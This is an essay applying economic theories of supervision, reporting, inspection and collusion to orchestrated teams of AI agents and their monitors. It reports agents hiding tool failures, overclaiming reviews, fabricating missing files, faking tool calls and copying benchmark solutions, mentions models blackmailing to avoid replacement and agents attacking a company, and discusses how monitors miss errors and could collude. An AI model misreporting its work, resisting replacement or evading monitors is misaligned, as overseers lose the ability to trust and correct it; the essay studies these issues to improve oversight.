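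Calvo and Wellisz (1978) showed in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* that the limit on a firm's size depends on how supervision works. In their model, workers dislike effort and lose pay for any time a supervisor catches them idling. Supervisors dislike effort too, so someone has to supervise them.

If workers know when a supervisor is watching, they work only then. To get ten people to work half of each week, the firm needs five person-weeks of supervision each week. The supervisors also work only when watched, so each layer above them must supply the same five person-weeks, and the owner at the top cannot do that alone. In this case, loss of control limits the firm's size.

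If workers can't tell when someone is watching, one supervisor can keep several people working, and the limit disappears. Suppose an owner makes 5 by supervising a team and could make 2 by doing production work alone. Adding a layer turns each production worker into a supervisor. For each one, the firm loses 2 of output and gains a team worth 5, so it earns about 3 more. The owner can keep adding layers indefinitely, because each supervisor has the same reasons to work as the people below.

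Qian's *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy* (1994) restores the limit by assuming that output depends on the effort of every manager above the worker as well as the worker's own. These efforts are multiplied together, so if nobody can work at full capacity, their product is close to zero in a very tall firm, much as in Williamson's formula. Mookherjee objects that Qian doesn't explain why a manager's effort should matter apart from its effect on subordinates.

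In an AI system, the missing explanation is that the orchestrator writes the assignments. If these are vague, as in Anthropic's semiconductor example, even diligent sub-agents may duplicate one another's work. Qian's assumption may therefore suit AI systems better than firms. Calvo and Wellisz's argument suits AI systems less well, because it relies on the fear of losing pay. But it shows that tall structures don't necessarily lose control, so the size of any loss in an AI system needs to be measured.

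### Why reports grow vaguer

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied deliberate distortion in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose a project's progress could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and its manager wants headquarters to believe it is further along than it is, by an amount *b*. Headquarters can't check, but it knows about the bias. If it simply subtracted *b* from the manager's figure, the manager would add *b* twice, and so on. Exact figures therefore become useless, and only rough grades remain credible. If every level of progress is equally likely, the number of grades *N* must satisfy

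2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With a bias of 5 percentage points, the manager can credibly use at most three grades: below 13%, from 13% to 47%, and above 47%. With a bias of 10 points, the manager can use at most two, below and above 30%. At 25 points or more, nothing the manager says conveys any information.

In this theory, headquarters is never systematically fooled, because it knows the bias and allows for it, but it does lose detail. AI agents usually fail in the opposite way, by giving a confident and specific account of work they did not do to a user who has no reason to discount it.

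### Failures hidden from the level above

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested how often this happens. They borrowed the idea of upward deception from research on employees who hide bad news from their bosses. They define it as a final report that indicates more success than the record of the agent's actions does, whether or not the agent intends to deceive anyone.

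The researchers gave 11 models 200 tasks in areas such as medicine, economics and law, and each task contained one of five obstacles. GPT-5 judged whether the model had told the user about the obstacle.

| Obstacle | What counted as hiding it | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools for reading the file were broken | Answering without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
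| The file lacked the information needed | Answering without reporting the gap | 76.4% | 55% to 90% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one lay beside it | Using the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90% |
| The agent had no download tool and had a second task to do afterwards | Not reporting the failed download | 72.0% | 30% to 97.5% |
| The file to download did not exist | Not reporting the failed download | 60.7% | 0% to 82.5% |

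When the requested file did not exist, some agents wrote it themselves, saved it under the requested name and then analyzed it. This happened in 45% of such cases on average. GPT-5 reported every missing file, but when its reading tools were broken, it hid the failure 62.5% of the time. An agent's honesty about one obstacle therefore does not reliably predict its honesty about another.

Guo and colleagues also told three of the models not to guess and to report any problem. This reduced concealment from 64% to 25% in one model, from 83% to 50% in another and from 78% to 30% in the third. They describe the benefit as limited. The reductions are large, but concealment is still too common for an operator to rely on the reports.

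Concealment fell by 22 to 40 percentage points when the three models no longer had to answer in a fixed form, such as one option from a list. Orchestrators commonly give sub-agents a format for their answers, so a format with no place to report failure may cause some of the concealment. Removing the second task, so that the agent only had to download a file, also reduced concealment, by 2.5 to 20 points.

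### Newer measurements

Newer models have replaced all 11 of those models. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six others, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, which have also been replaced. Each model received a request and a tool's error message, then wrote its reply to the user. Human raters judged 3,600 replies.

With ordinary instructions, 22.8% of the replies falsely reported success. An instruction to be open about failures reduced this to 9.3%, and a form with fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action reduced it to 0.8%. For Sonnet 5 the three figures were 34%, 3% and 0%. Raters also found 98.8% of the replies that used the form useful, compared with 74.9% under ordinary instructions.

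The form came with its own wording and rules, so the experiment doesn't show which part helped. Still, the result fits Guo and colleagues' finding about formats. In the first three models Zhu and colleagues tested, the false success rate reached 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed options, and was close to zero when the request was neutral or merely urgent. A field for limitations gives the agent somewhere to report bad news. But every tool in the experiment failed, so we can't tell whether the form would also lead agents to deny real successes.

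An agent that skips part of a long task gets no error message, so the omission is easier to overlook than a tool failure. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service. All the tools worked, and every collection fitted into the model's context. A program checked each agent's record to see which files it had opened, and counted a file if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

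Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs they misled the user, either by claiming a full review (52.8%) or by not mentioning the gap (27.5%). The rate ranged from 59% for Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

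Smyth and colleagues then required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to sub-agents. More runs covered every file, but agents misled the user in 83% to 100% of the runs that did not, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this share was higher than when they had to work alone. One possible reason is that the lead agent does not know what its sub-agents skipped. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues cite, that the model can pass on sub-agents' claims without verifying them. Delegation may also have changed which reviews stayed incomplete, so the two groups of runs may not be comparable.

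These figures do not describe agents' work in general. The test has only five scenarios, and its designers made the collections large and scattered because simpler ones did not reliably produce the problem. Other tests show progress. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. Yet Fable 5 misled the user in 40 of its 53 incomplete file reviews, so the improvement in its coding summaries had not carried over to its file reviews.

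Guo et al. and Smyth et al. both suspect that training is the cause, because it rewards answers that look complete. A grader who reads only the final answer may give a lower score to an agent that admits a gap. Neither study tested this explanation, but if it is right, agents would have something like the manager's bias in Crawford and Sobel's model.

### What an orchestrator adds

In Williamson's model, an extra layer can only add losses, but a supervisor may also catch mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) provides evidence on both effects. It compares single agents with four kinds of group: independent agents whose answers a program simply joins together, agents under an orchestrator, agents that debate as equals, and a mixture of the last two. The comparison covers 260 combinations of structure, model and type of task. The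 nine models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer current.

Groups under an orchestrator did 80.8% better than single agents on financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. Groups of independent agents did 70% worse than single agents on planning tasks in Minecraft. A single agent needed three steps to make a wall, which were to look up the recipe, move the materials and craft the item. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see. Groups did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all tasks and group structures.

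The study's best-known figures are for error amplification, which was 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for those under an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues estimated these figures from the tokens in the agents' records to measure how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers the agents gave. They put the ratio of final error rates at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates imply a similar or smaller effect, since single agents failed 53% of tasks, independent groups 63%, and groups with an orchestrator 54%.

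Amplification also did not help predict performance once Kim and colleagues controlled for other factors. Their full statistical model explains 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to, or 41% with a different measure of the AI models' ability. A version with only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the measurements of how agents coordinate add little. The full model was better at ranking structures, and correctly identified the best one in 87% of held-out cases.

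Orchestrators did catch some mistakes. Factual errors were 22.7% less common in groups with some way of checking one another's work than in single agents. Omissions of earlier facts the agent needed were also rarer, at 8.3% with an orchestrator compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. A layer can make a report more accurate but less complete. Suppose agents at the bottom submit 900 true findings and 100 false ones, and each layer drops a tenth of the true ones and catches half of the false ones. After two layers, 729 true and 25 false findings remain. The share of false findings has fallen from 10% to about 3%, but 171 true findings never reach the person at the top.

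In Qian's best hierarchy, effort is greatest at the top. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that an operator should instead put the stronger models at the bottom. On a web-browsing test, groups with strong sub-agents and a weak orchestrator did better than groups with the reverse arrangement, for models from all three developers. One test is too few to settle the point, but the result is plausible if an orchestrator can choose among its sub-agents' findings and cannot supply what they missed.

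Kim and colleagues also warn that with more than three or four agents, each has too few tokens to reason well. This follows from their design, which gave a group the same total budget as a single agent, an average of 4,800 tokens per trial. OpenAI's 10,000 agents did not have to share a fixed budget like this.

### Reading the record instead of the report

Each layer can work only with what it receives. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, applies a theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality, to results that one agent passes to another. If *X* is what the sub-agent saw, *Y* its report and *Z* whatever the orchestrator makes of that report, then

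*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. However clever the orchestrator is, it cannot recover from a summary what the summary left out.

The inequality no longer applies if the orchestrator can also read *X*. This is where AI systems differ most from firms. When a foreman leaves something out of a report, the facts may exist only in the foreman's memory. The operator of an AI system can store every message and command, so an omission need not be permanent. In Williamson's example, four layers keep 66% of the original. If the person at the top uses the record to recover half of what is missing, the share rises to 83%, slightly more than two layers would keep without a record.

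Reading the records of what agents did can reveal problems that scores alone would not show. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an audit of stored records from 15 tests of AI agents. On one science test, 331 of 494 records (67%) showed problems that affected the score, mostly because agents had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. The share was below 22% on each of the other 14 tests, and five of those had no such cases.

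An operator can rarely read everything. If 10,000 agents each write 30,000 tokens, a person would need more than seven years of full-time work to read the result. The operator will usually have other AI agents read the record and summarize it, which adds another layer. *TraceSIR* (2026) presents one such system, in which several agents condense long records of failed tasks and write a report on what went wrong. Summarizing agents can also leave things out, but they work directly from the original record, so their summaries aren't affected by what was lost in the layers in between. The operator can also send them back to the record with a more specific question.

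Firms have considered similar ways around the chain of command. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* used Williamson's model to simulate dual hierarchies, mentoring and stronger links between bosses and subordinates in organizations with 3 to 11 levels. A second channel is valuable if it loses different facts from the first. Two independent channels that each pass on 66% of the facts would together pass on 88%. Two chains of agents running on the same model would together pass on less, because the model's flaws would make both chains lose some of the same facts.

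A program can check some of what agents report. Smyth and colleagues' program compared the list of files with the record of what each agent had opened, and found every gap without relying on a model's judgment. An operator can use the same method to check claims about any action that leaves a record, such as running a test or consulting a database. The orchestrator could then receive each report with an automatically generated list of what the agent did not do, since people need to know about omissions but are unlikely to look for them.

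This record, like a record of charges, has to come from the operator's own software. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. At least 96 of about 1,300 records contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, and some agents had expected a grader to inspect their records.

A trustworthy record also brings an AI system closer to the second case in Calvo and Wellisz's model, because an agent cannot tell which of its steps someone will later read. Whether this improves the agent's behavior depends on whether training has taught it to respond to the possibility of being read. How much of the record to read is a separate question that depends on the resources reading takes.

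### What this implies for span and depth

Instructions can lose less information going down than reports lose going up, because every layer can receive the original wording. Agents may still misunderstand or ignore that wording, but adding layers then doesn't distort it.

Reports have to become shorter because an orchestrator can hold only a limited amount of text at once. One with room for 200,000 tokens can hold about 130 reports of 1,500 tokens each. To direct 1,000 sub-agents, it has to accept much shorter reports, read them in batches, or add a layer of agents in between.

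Using fewer layers preserves more information only if the wider span doesn't make each layer lose too much. An operator with 10,000 sub-agents could use four layers with a span of 10 or two layers with a span of 100. If each of the four layers keeps 90% of the information, each of the two layers must keep more than 81% (0.9²) for the flatter structure to be better. An orchestrator that skims 100 reports may well keep less than that. It is more likely to keep enough if the reports follow a fixed form, with a field for what the agent did not do and references to the stored originals, because it can then read the unusual ones in full.

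Kim and colleagues' groups had at most one layer of orchestration, and Smyth and colleagues did not vary the number of layers, so neither study shows whether information losses among AI agents multiply across layers as Williamson assumed. An operator could test this by planting known facts at the bottom and counting how many reach the top through one, two and three layers, with the same model and token budget. If each layer lost a similar share, a tall structure would lose a lot of information even with good agents. If most of the loss came from the first summary, the operator could add layers fairly safely and should focus on the sub-agents' own reports.

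## How much to inspect and how much to delegate

A complete record is useful only if someone reads it, and reading takes time or tokens. Economists have two kinds of theory about how much a principal should check. In theories of inspection, checking a small share of the work can keep subordinates honest in all of it, because they want to avoid the penalty for being caught. In theories of authority, checking can do harm, because subordinates take less initiative when a superior often overrules them. Both effects depend on how the subordinate responds to the prospect of a check.

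### The inspection condition

Suppose a subordinate can take a shortcut, such as skipping half of the files in a review. It gains *g* if nobody notices. If an inspector catches it, it forfeits the gain and loses a further *L*. With a chance of inspection *p*, the shortcut is worth on average (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*, so it doesn't pay if

*p* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*).

If *g* is 1 and *L* is 9, the principal has to inspect 10% of the work. If *L* is 1, the principal has to inspect 50%, as in the earlier example of managers who padded their budget requests. If the principal merely discards bad work, *L* is 0 and the principal has to inspect everything. These figures assume that inspectors notice every shortcut. If they notice half, the principal has to inspect 20% of the work when *L* is 9 and all of it when *L* is 1, and no amount of inspection is enough when *L* is 0.

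In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker used similar reasoning to ask how much a society should spend on catching criminals. Police and courts use up resources, while a fine only moves money from one person to another. If offenders care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few severely. Becker thought this might help explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with a low chance of capture.

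The policy works less well on people who like taking risks. Becker cites studies of seven felonies, which found that the chance of conviction usually affected crime more than the size of the punishment did. An operator could test an AI agent for the same tendency by offering it a shortcut worth 1 point, once with a 10% chance of losing 9 points and once with a 50% chance of losing 1. Both versions are exactly at the threshold, so a difference in behavior would show whether the agent responds more to the odds or to the penalty.

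Limited liability is a more serious obstacle, because a principal can't take more than the subordinate has. If the subordinate has only 1 to lose, the principal must inspect 50% of the time, whatever penalty the contract states.

### Choosing which reports to verify

A principal can also save on inspection by checking only certain reports. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied an investor and a firm that alone knows how much its project earned. The investor can pay for an audit that reveals the truth. The best contract looks like ordinary debt. The firm promises a fixed payment, and the investor audits only if the firm reports that it can't pay in full.

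Suppose the firm owes 110 and has earned 150. It gains nothing by claiming to have earned 60, because the claim would trigger an audit. Most firms pay, so nobody has to examine their accounts. Townsend also found that auditing bad reports at random can be better than auditing all of them.

The general rule is to verify the reports that a dishonest subordinate would want to make. A dishonest borrower would report bad news, but a dishonest AI agent would usually report good news, such as having finished the task. An operator should therefore accept most admissions of failure and focus its checks on claims of success. This rule avoids fewer checks than it does in lending, because most agents claim success while few borrowers default.

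Townsend assumes that audits are always accurate. This is nearly true when a program lists which files an agent opened, but not when a reviewer judges whether a legal argument is sound.

### What an AI agent can lose

AI agents own nothing, so *L* has to be something other than money. The nearest substitutes are retraining the model, withdrawing it and withholding later assignments, but these often affect someone other than the agent that took the shortcut.

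Retraining changes later versions of the model, after the run that took the shortcut has ended. The inspection condition still applies because training reinforces whatever scores better on average, whether or not the model anticipates a penalty. If honest work scores zero, a shortcut averages (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*. Limited liability doesn't matter here, because a developer can set a score as far below zero as it likes. In principle, inspecting 10% of attempts would be enough to discourage the shortcut if the penalty were more than 9 times *g*. But if inspectors regularly miss some kinds of shortcut, training may teach the model to use those.

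Withdrawing a model affects every agent that runs on it, including those that did good work. The developer loses sales, so the threat of withdrawal gives it a reason to train its models carefully. But if training has left the agents disposed to avoid replacement, as in the 2025 tests in which models blackmailed people, the threat could make them behave worse by giving them a reason to hide their shortcuts. An operator that depends on a model may also lose more by withdrawing it than it lost from the shortcut, in which case the threat isn't credible.

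The threat of losing later assignments can't deter a sub-agent that exists for one task. It changes a long-running agent's behavior only if the threat is in the agent's context and training has taught the agent to respond to it. The threat works best on a company that supplies agents. If the company saves $1 per task by secretly using a cheaper model, and would lose $99 in future profit if the client found out, checking 1% of tasks is enough. If the test detects only half of the substitutions, the client has to check 2%.

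Once training is over, the typical sub-agent has almost nothing to lose. Written warnings can still reduce cheating, as they did in Kouremetis's experiment, but they work as instructions, so an operator can't use the formula to calculate how many agents will obey them.

### Inspection that finds and repairs errors

Inspection can be worthwhile even if it deters nobody, because it lets the operator correct mistakes before they do harm. The operator should inspect a piece of work if

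chance of an error × chance of finding it × harm avoided > cost of inspection.

Suppose 2% of an agent's reports contain an error that would cost $500, and a reviewer finds 80% of such errors. Each review prevents $8 of harm on average, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that. This calculation does not depend on what the agent wants or expects.

This kind of inspection improves only the work it covers. A reviewer who reads a random 10% of the reports removes 8% of the harm, whereas a deterrent with the same coverage could in theory prevent every shortcut. Operators of AI agents will therefore usually have to inspect a larger share of the work than firms do, or choose more carefully what to inspect.

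Checks meant to deter misconduct have to be unpredictable, as in Calvo and Wellisz's model. Checks meant to catch honest errors can follow a fixed rule, such as reviewing every change to the payment software, because such errors are no more likely in work that nobody checks.

### Formal and real authority

A superior who signs off on every decision may control few of them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a subordinate looks for a good project and proposes it to a superior, who may investigate too. An informed superior picks the best project for the firm, while an uninformed one approves the subordinate's proposal because choosing blindly would be worse. A superior with too many subordinates has little time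 to investigate and so approves most of what they propose.

Investigating more has a cost besides the superior's time. Subordinates search partly in the hope of getting the project they prefer, so they search less if they expect the superior to overrule them. Suppose the superior's favorite project is worth 100 to the firm and the subordinate's favorite is worth 60 on average. The superior learns the facts with probability *E*, and the subordinate, who makes less effort as *E* rises, finds a project with probability 1 − *E*. The firm gets on average

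100*E* + 60(1 − *E*)².

The superior's expected payoff is 60 with no investigation. If the superior is informed 20% of the time, it falls to 58.4, even before subtracting the cost of investigating. The superior has to be informed more than a third of the time to do better than approving everything.

An AI agent does not search harder when it expects to get its way. If the subordinate in the example always found a project, 20% oversight would raise the firm's average from 60 to 68. The main argument against close control, that it discourages subordinates from searching, is therefore weak for AI agents, although superiors can still be overloaded. An operator could test this by telling some agents that reviewers reject most proposals and others that they reject few, then comparing how thoroughly the agents search.

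Oversight could still weaken initiative through training. Aghion and Tirole point out that when a superior intervenes, the result becomes a worse measure of the subordinate's performance because it depends less on what the subordinate did. If a reviewer rewrites an agent's answer and the developer scores the corrected version, training rewards the agent for the reviewer's work, so the developer should score the original answer.

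Aghion and Tirole also prove that, in their model, a firm should give each superior more subordinates than would be profitable if the subordinates' behavior stayed the same. An overloaded superior can credibly promise not to interfere, and the subordinates respond with more initiative. If AI agents don't respond this way, an operator gains nothing from overloading its reviewers, so copying the number of subordinates per manager from well-run firms may give each reviewer too many agents.

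Even among people, checking reduces initiative only when it means second-guessing their judgments. When everyone knows beforehand which actions are wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, more checking always improves behavior. An operator can therefore check for forbidden actions as often as its budget allows.

A superior can also let the subordinate go ahead and intervene later. If stopping a project means a loss of 5, the superior will stop it only when continuing would lose more than 5. This arrangement suits actions that an operator can easily undo, such as editing a draft. Actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file, should require approval beforehand. Approval is a weaker check under time pressure, because superiors in the model investigate less when a decision is urgent. The operator should therefore ask for proposals early enough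 to leave time for review.

### Asking, delegating and knowing less

Instead of investigating, a superior can ask the subordinate for information and then decide. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows that delegating the decision is better than asking, unless the conflict of interest is too large compared with the superior's uncertainty.

Crawford and Sobel's model of biased reports shows why. Suppose the right budget for a project could be anywhere from 0 to 100, and its manager always wants 5 more than headquarters does. If headquarters delegates the decision, the budget is always 5 too high, for a squared error of 25. If headquarters instead asks the manager for a report and sets the budget itself, the manager can credibly report only which of three ranges the right budget is in. So much information is lost that the average squared error rises to about 159.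 Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually hurts the superior, unless the conflict is extreme.

Whether to delegate matters less for yes-or-no decisions. *Accept or Reject* finds that an uninformed superior who listens to a recommendation ends up with the same result as one who delegates. This implies that when a person must approve an AI agent's actions but knows only what the agent has chosen to report, the approval step may add nothing. To make a difference, the reviewer needs evidence from another source, such as the record or an automated check.

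Bester and Krähmer (2007), in *Delegation and Incentives*, consider delegation when the subordinate must also be motivated to carry out the chosen project. They find that a superior should then delegate less often, and never to a subordinate with limited liability. Sub-agents, like such subordinates, have nothing to lose, but they don't need a bonus to carry out an unwelcome project, so the result applies mainly to small companies that supply agents.

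Economists have even argued that a principal can know too much. In *Arm's Length Relationships*, Crémer (1995) argues that easier access to information about performance can make threats less credible. A manager may threaten to dismiss anyone who misses a target, but if the manager can easily find out that a capable worker was just unlucky, the manager will want to keep that worker. Workers expect this, so they work less hard. In *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, Crémer (2009) found that restricting information can also give a subordinate stronger incentives to reveal what it knows.

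Neither argument gives an operator a reason to keep fewer records of its own agents. Expecting forgiveness doesn't make a sub-agent slack off, and an operator can have software enforce a strict rule automatically. Crémer's first argument is more relevant to outside suppliers, since a client that can see that a failure was bad luck may renew a contract it had threatened to cancel.

### Ray's model of AI teams

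Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, applies this kind of theory directly to AI agents. A designer chooses how many agents to use and pays each a share of the team's measured output. The measure is noisy, and it gets worse faster than the team grows. Because the agents dislike risk, the designer has to compensate them for the noise. The best bonus per unit of output is

*b* = *q* / (1 + *rcG*(*n*)σ²),

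where *q* is the value of a unit of output, *r* is the agents' aversion to risk and *c* reflects the cost of effort. The noise has variance *G*(*n*)σ², which rises with the number of agents, *n*.

Suppose *G*(*n*) is *n*² and *rc*σ² is 0.01. The best team then has 10 agents, each with a bonus of *q*/2. If the variance of the noise quadruples, the best team shrinks to 5 agents, each still with a bonus of *q*/2. A designer who kept all 10 would have to cut the bonus to *q*/5. Ray concludes that designers should respond to changing conditions by adjusting team size rather than incentives.

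The bonus stays exactly the same only if the agents are identical and *G* is a power of *n*, as in the example. Ray also adds a supervisor agent to make the measure more accurate. Its best bonus is *b*√(*n*/2), which halves when a team shrinks from 8 to 2. In Ray's simulations, worse measurement leads to smaller teams and therefore less supervision. A supervisor is most useful when measurement is moderately difficult. If measurement is easy, an ordinary program is enough, and if it is very hard, motivating the supervisor costs too much.

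Ray also states that the best supervisors belong with the best workers, but doesn't formally prove it. In the model, though, a supervisor is particularly valuable when the workers are good. To test the claim on AI agents, a developer would have to combine strong and weak orchestrators with strong and weak sub-agents, and see whether a better orchestrator helps strong sub-agents more than weak ones. Kim and colleagues found that strong sub-agents under a weak orchestrator beat weak sub-agents under a strong one, but this doesn't answer the question.

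The assumption that agents are identical fits copies of one AI model better than any group of people. The assumptions that they are self-interested and risk-averse are harder to defend. Ray argues that a low payoff could use up an agent's budget and force it to shut down, and that *r* can also represent a preference for safety. The first argument could apply to agents that earn and spend their own credits, but not to sub-agents whose tokens one operator pays for. A preference for safety belongs to the designer, and there is no reason it should make agents dislike uncertain payoffs.

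The results depend heavily on this assumption. If *r* is zero, the best bonus is always *q* and the best team has no size limit. Real teams of AI agents do have limits, such as the orchestrator's context, but these are not in the model. Changing the number of agents may still be better than changing their rewards, because an operator can do it in seconds but usually can't retrain the agents.

### What makes inspection cheaper

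AI systems are easier to inspect than firms in some ways. An operator with complete logs can inspect work long after it was done, so it doesn't have to decide in advance what to watch. When a problem appears, the operator can search every earlier run for the same pattern.

An operator can also restart an agent from a saved point and repeat a run 20 times, whereas a manager can't ask an employee to forget yesterday's task and do it again. If the agent makes the same mistake in 15 of those runs, the mistake was not bad luck. This works less well for tasks that depend on a changing website or another person's reply.

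Finally, what an inspector learns about one agent often applies to its copies. If a flaw affects 5% of a model's outputs, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example, whether the system produced 1,000 outputs or 100,000. Correcting the instructions may then fix the flaw in every copy. But copies with different contexts can behave differently, as Vaid's agents did when some had a cheating neighbor, so the operator should sample from every part of the system.

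### What stays expensive

Copies of a model also share blind spots, which makes extra reviewers less useful. Suppose a reviewer agent misses 20% of errors. If reviewers' misses were independent, two would together miss 4%, and ten would miss almost none. Suppose instead that half of a single reviewer's misses are errors the model can never recognize. Two reviewers then miss about 11%, and ten still miss 10%. To find the errors the model can't recognize, the operator needs a different model, a program or a person. Even these help only if they report their findings honestly.

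Adding more agents doesn't reduce the time a person needs to review each record. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, leading AI companies have AI monitors read the records of agents they use internally, and people examine whatever the monitors flag. The workload for these people depends greatly on the number of false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 records show serious misconduct, and a monitor flags 90 of those and 1% of the rest. People then have 1,089 flagged records to examine, of which about 8% show serious misconduct. At five minutes per record, the review takes about 91 hours.

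A stricter monitor might catch only 70 of the 100 cases but flag 0.1% of the harmless records. Reviewers would then have 170 flags to check, which would take 14 hours. The first monitor catches more cases, but Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that overloaded reviewers will mostly accept whatever they see. The stricter monitor could therefore lead people to identify more of the misconduct. Designers faced this problem long before language models. In *Execution Monitoring in Agent Teams*, Berry, Wilkins and Lee (2003) proposed estimating the value of each alert so that a system would not overload its human operator.

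### Where people should look

The same idea can guide human review. A person's time is most useful where it prevents the most harm per minute, after programs and other AI agents have caught what they can. The figures in this table are invented to show how the comparison works.

| What a person reviews | Chance of a remaining error | Cost of the error | Chance of finding it | Minutes | Harm prevented per minute |
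|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A routine market report | 10% | $200 | 50% | 10 | $1 |
| A change to payment software | 1% | $100,000 | 30% | 60 | $5 |
| An assignment for 1,000 sub-agents | 5% | $10,000 | 50% | 10 | $25 |

People should review the original instructions and how the orchestrator divided the task before they read individual results, because a person can read the assignment quickly and one mistake in it affects 1,000 agents. A computer-checked proof would be a low priority for review, although someone should confirm that it proves the theorem the user wanted.

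Aghion and Tirole cite Chandler's observation that General Electric divided its executives' attention in a similar way in the 1980s. Headquarters ran its established businesses through budgets and bonuses and gave them little attention, but it was closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where performance was harder to measure. For AI agents, this means relying on tests to check work where the tests are reliable, and having people make the decisions that depend on judgment, especially irreversible ones.

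People should also review some records that the monitors did not flag, because otherwise nobody learns what the monitors miss. A random sample is unlikely to include rare problems. In the example, the first monitor missed 10 cases among almost 99,000 unflagged records, so a person who read 300 of those at random would have only about a 3% chance of seeing one. The operator can learn more by planting records of known misconduct and counting how many the monitors flag and how many of those the reviewers recognize. If reviewers recognize fewer of them as the number of flags rises, the operator should send them fewer flags or hire more reviewers.

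## When the monitor and the monitored cooperate

Inspection protects a principal only if the inspector reports what it finds. A subordinate may have good reason to offer the inspector something in return for silence, and both may be better off as a result. Economists call this collusion, which means cooperation among subordinates, or between a subordinate and its monitor, against the principal's interest.

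### Tirole's supervisor

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) gave the first formal account of bribes inside a hierarchy. In one example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer tests a sample and tells the owner how many faults there were. If the owner can see every payment between the worker and the engineer, the owner can easily get honest reports. The owner pays the engineer a fixed salary, so the engineer gains nothing by lying, and pays the worker according to the report.

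Now suppose the worker can secretly reward the engineer. The two do best by reporting few faults and sharing the extra pay. The owner could previously learn everything by paying the engineer a salary, but now can't learn anything from the engineer, however much they pay, and has no reason to employ one. The result is less extreme if the owner has some other sign of the parts' quality.

Tirole expected most hidden rewards to take forms other than money. As evidence that coalitions between supervisors and workers exist, he cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's research on two French state organizations. Foremen there usually sided with their workers, and managers found it very hard to learn from the foremen what went on in the workshops.

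### The price of a damaging report

In the standard version of the model, the supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it. For example, an auditor can hide a genuine invoice but can't convincingly fake one for a purchase that never happened. Baliga (1999), in *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information*, sets out a version that Tirole published in 1992, in which the supervisor receives only a fraction *k* of any bribe the subordinate pays and the rest is wasted.

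Suppose a job costs an efficient subordinate 20 and an inefficient one 30. The principal can't tell which it has and wants the job done in either case, so it pays 30. An efficient subordinate gains 10 from this, and would pay up to 10 to suppress proof of its real cost. If a fifth of any side payment is lost, the supervisor would receive at most 8. To get the proof, the principal must therefore offer the supervisor at least

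*k* × value of concealment = 0.8 × 10 = 8.

The principal then pays 20 for the job and 8 for the report, and saves 2, whereas it would save 10 with a supervisor who could not be bribed. The possibility of bribery removes four fifths of the supervisor's value, even though nobody in the model pays a bribe. If side payments lost none of their value, *k* would be 1 and the supervisor would be worthless.

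Severe penalties make a monitor's silence more valuable to the subordinate it oversees. If a subordinate gains 1 from a shortcut and would lose that gain plus a further 9 if reported, silence is worth 10 to it. If the penalty is only 1, silence is worth 2. Kofman and Lawarrée find in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993) that a principal should therefore not aim for maximum deterrence. This weakens Becker's argument for combining rare inspections with heavy penalties.

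### Ways to keep a supervisor honest

Rewarding damaging reports, as in the example, depends on the supervisor wanting the reward and the principal knowing roughly how much the subordinate would pay to suppress the report. It can also be wasteful. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, consider a principal who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones and so must reward both. In the example, a reward of 8 saves the principal 2 whenever proof exists. If the principal offers no reward and 90% of supervisors are honest anyway, the principal saves 9 on average. Ignoring any effect on deterrence, the principal should offer the reward only if fewer than a fifth of supervisors are honest.

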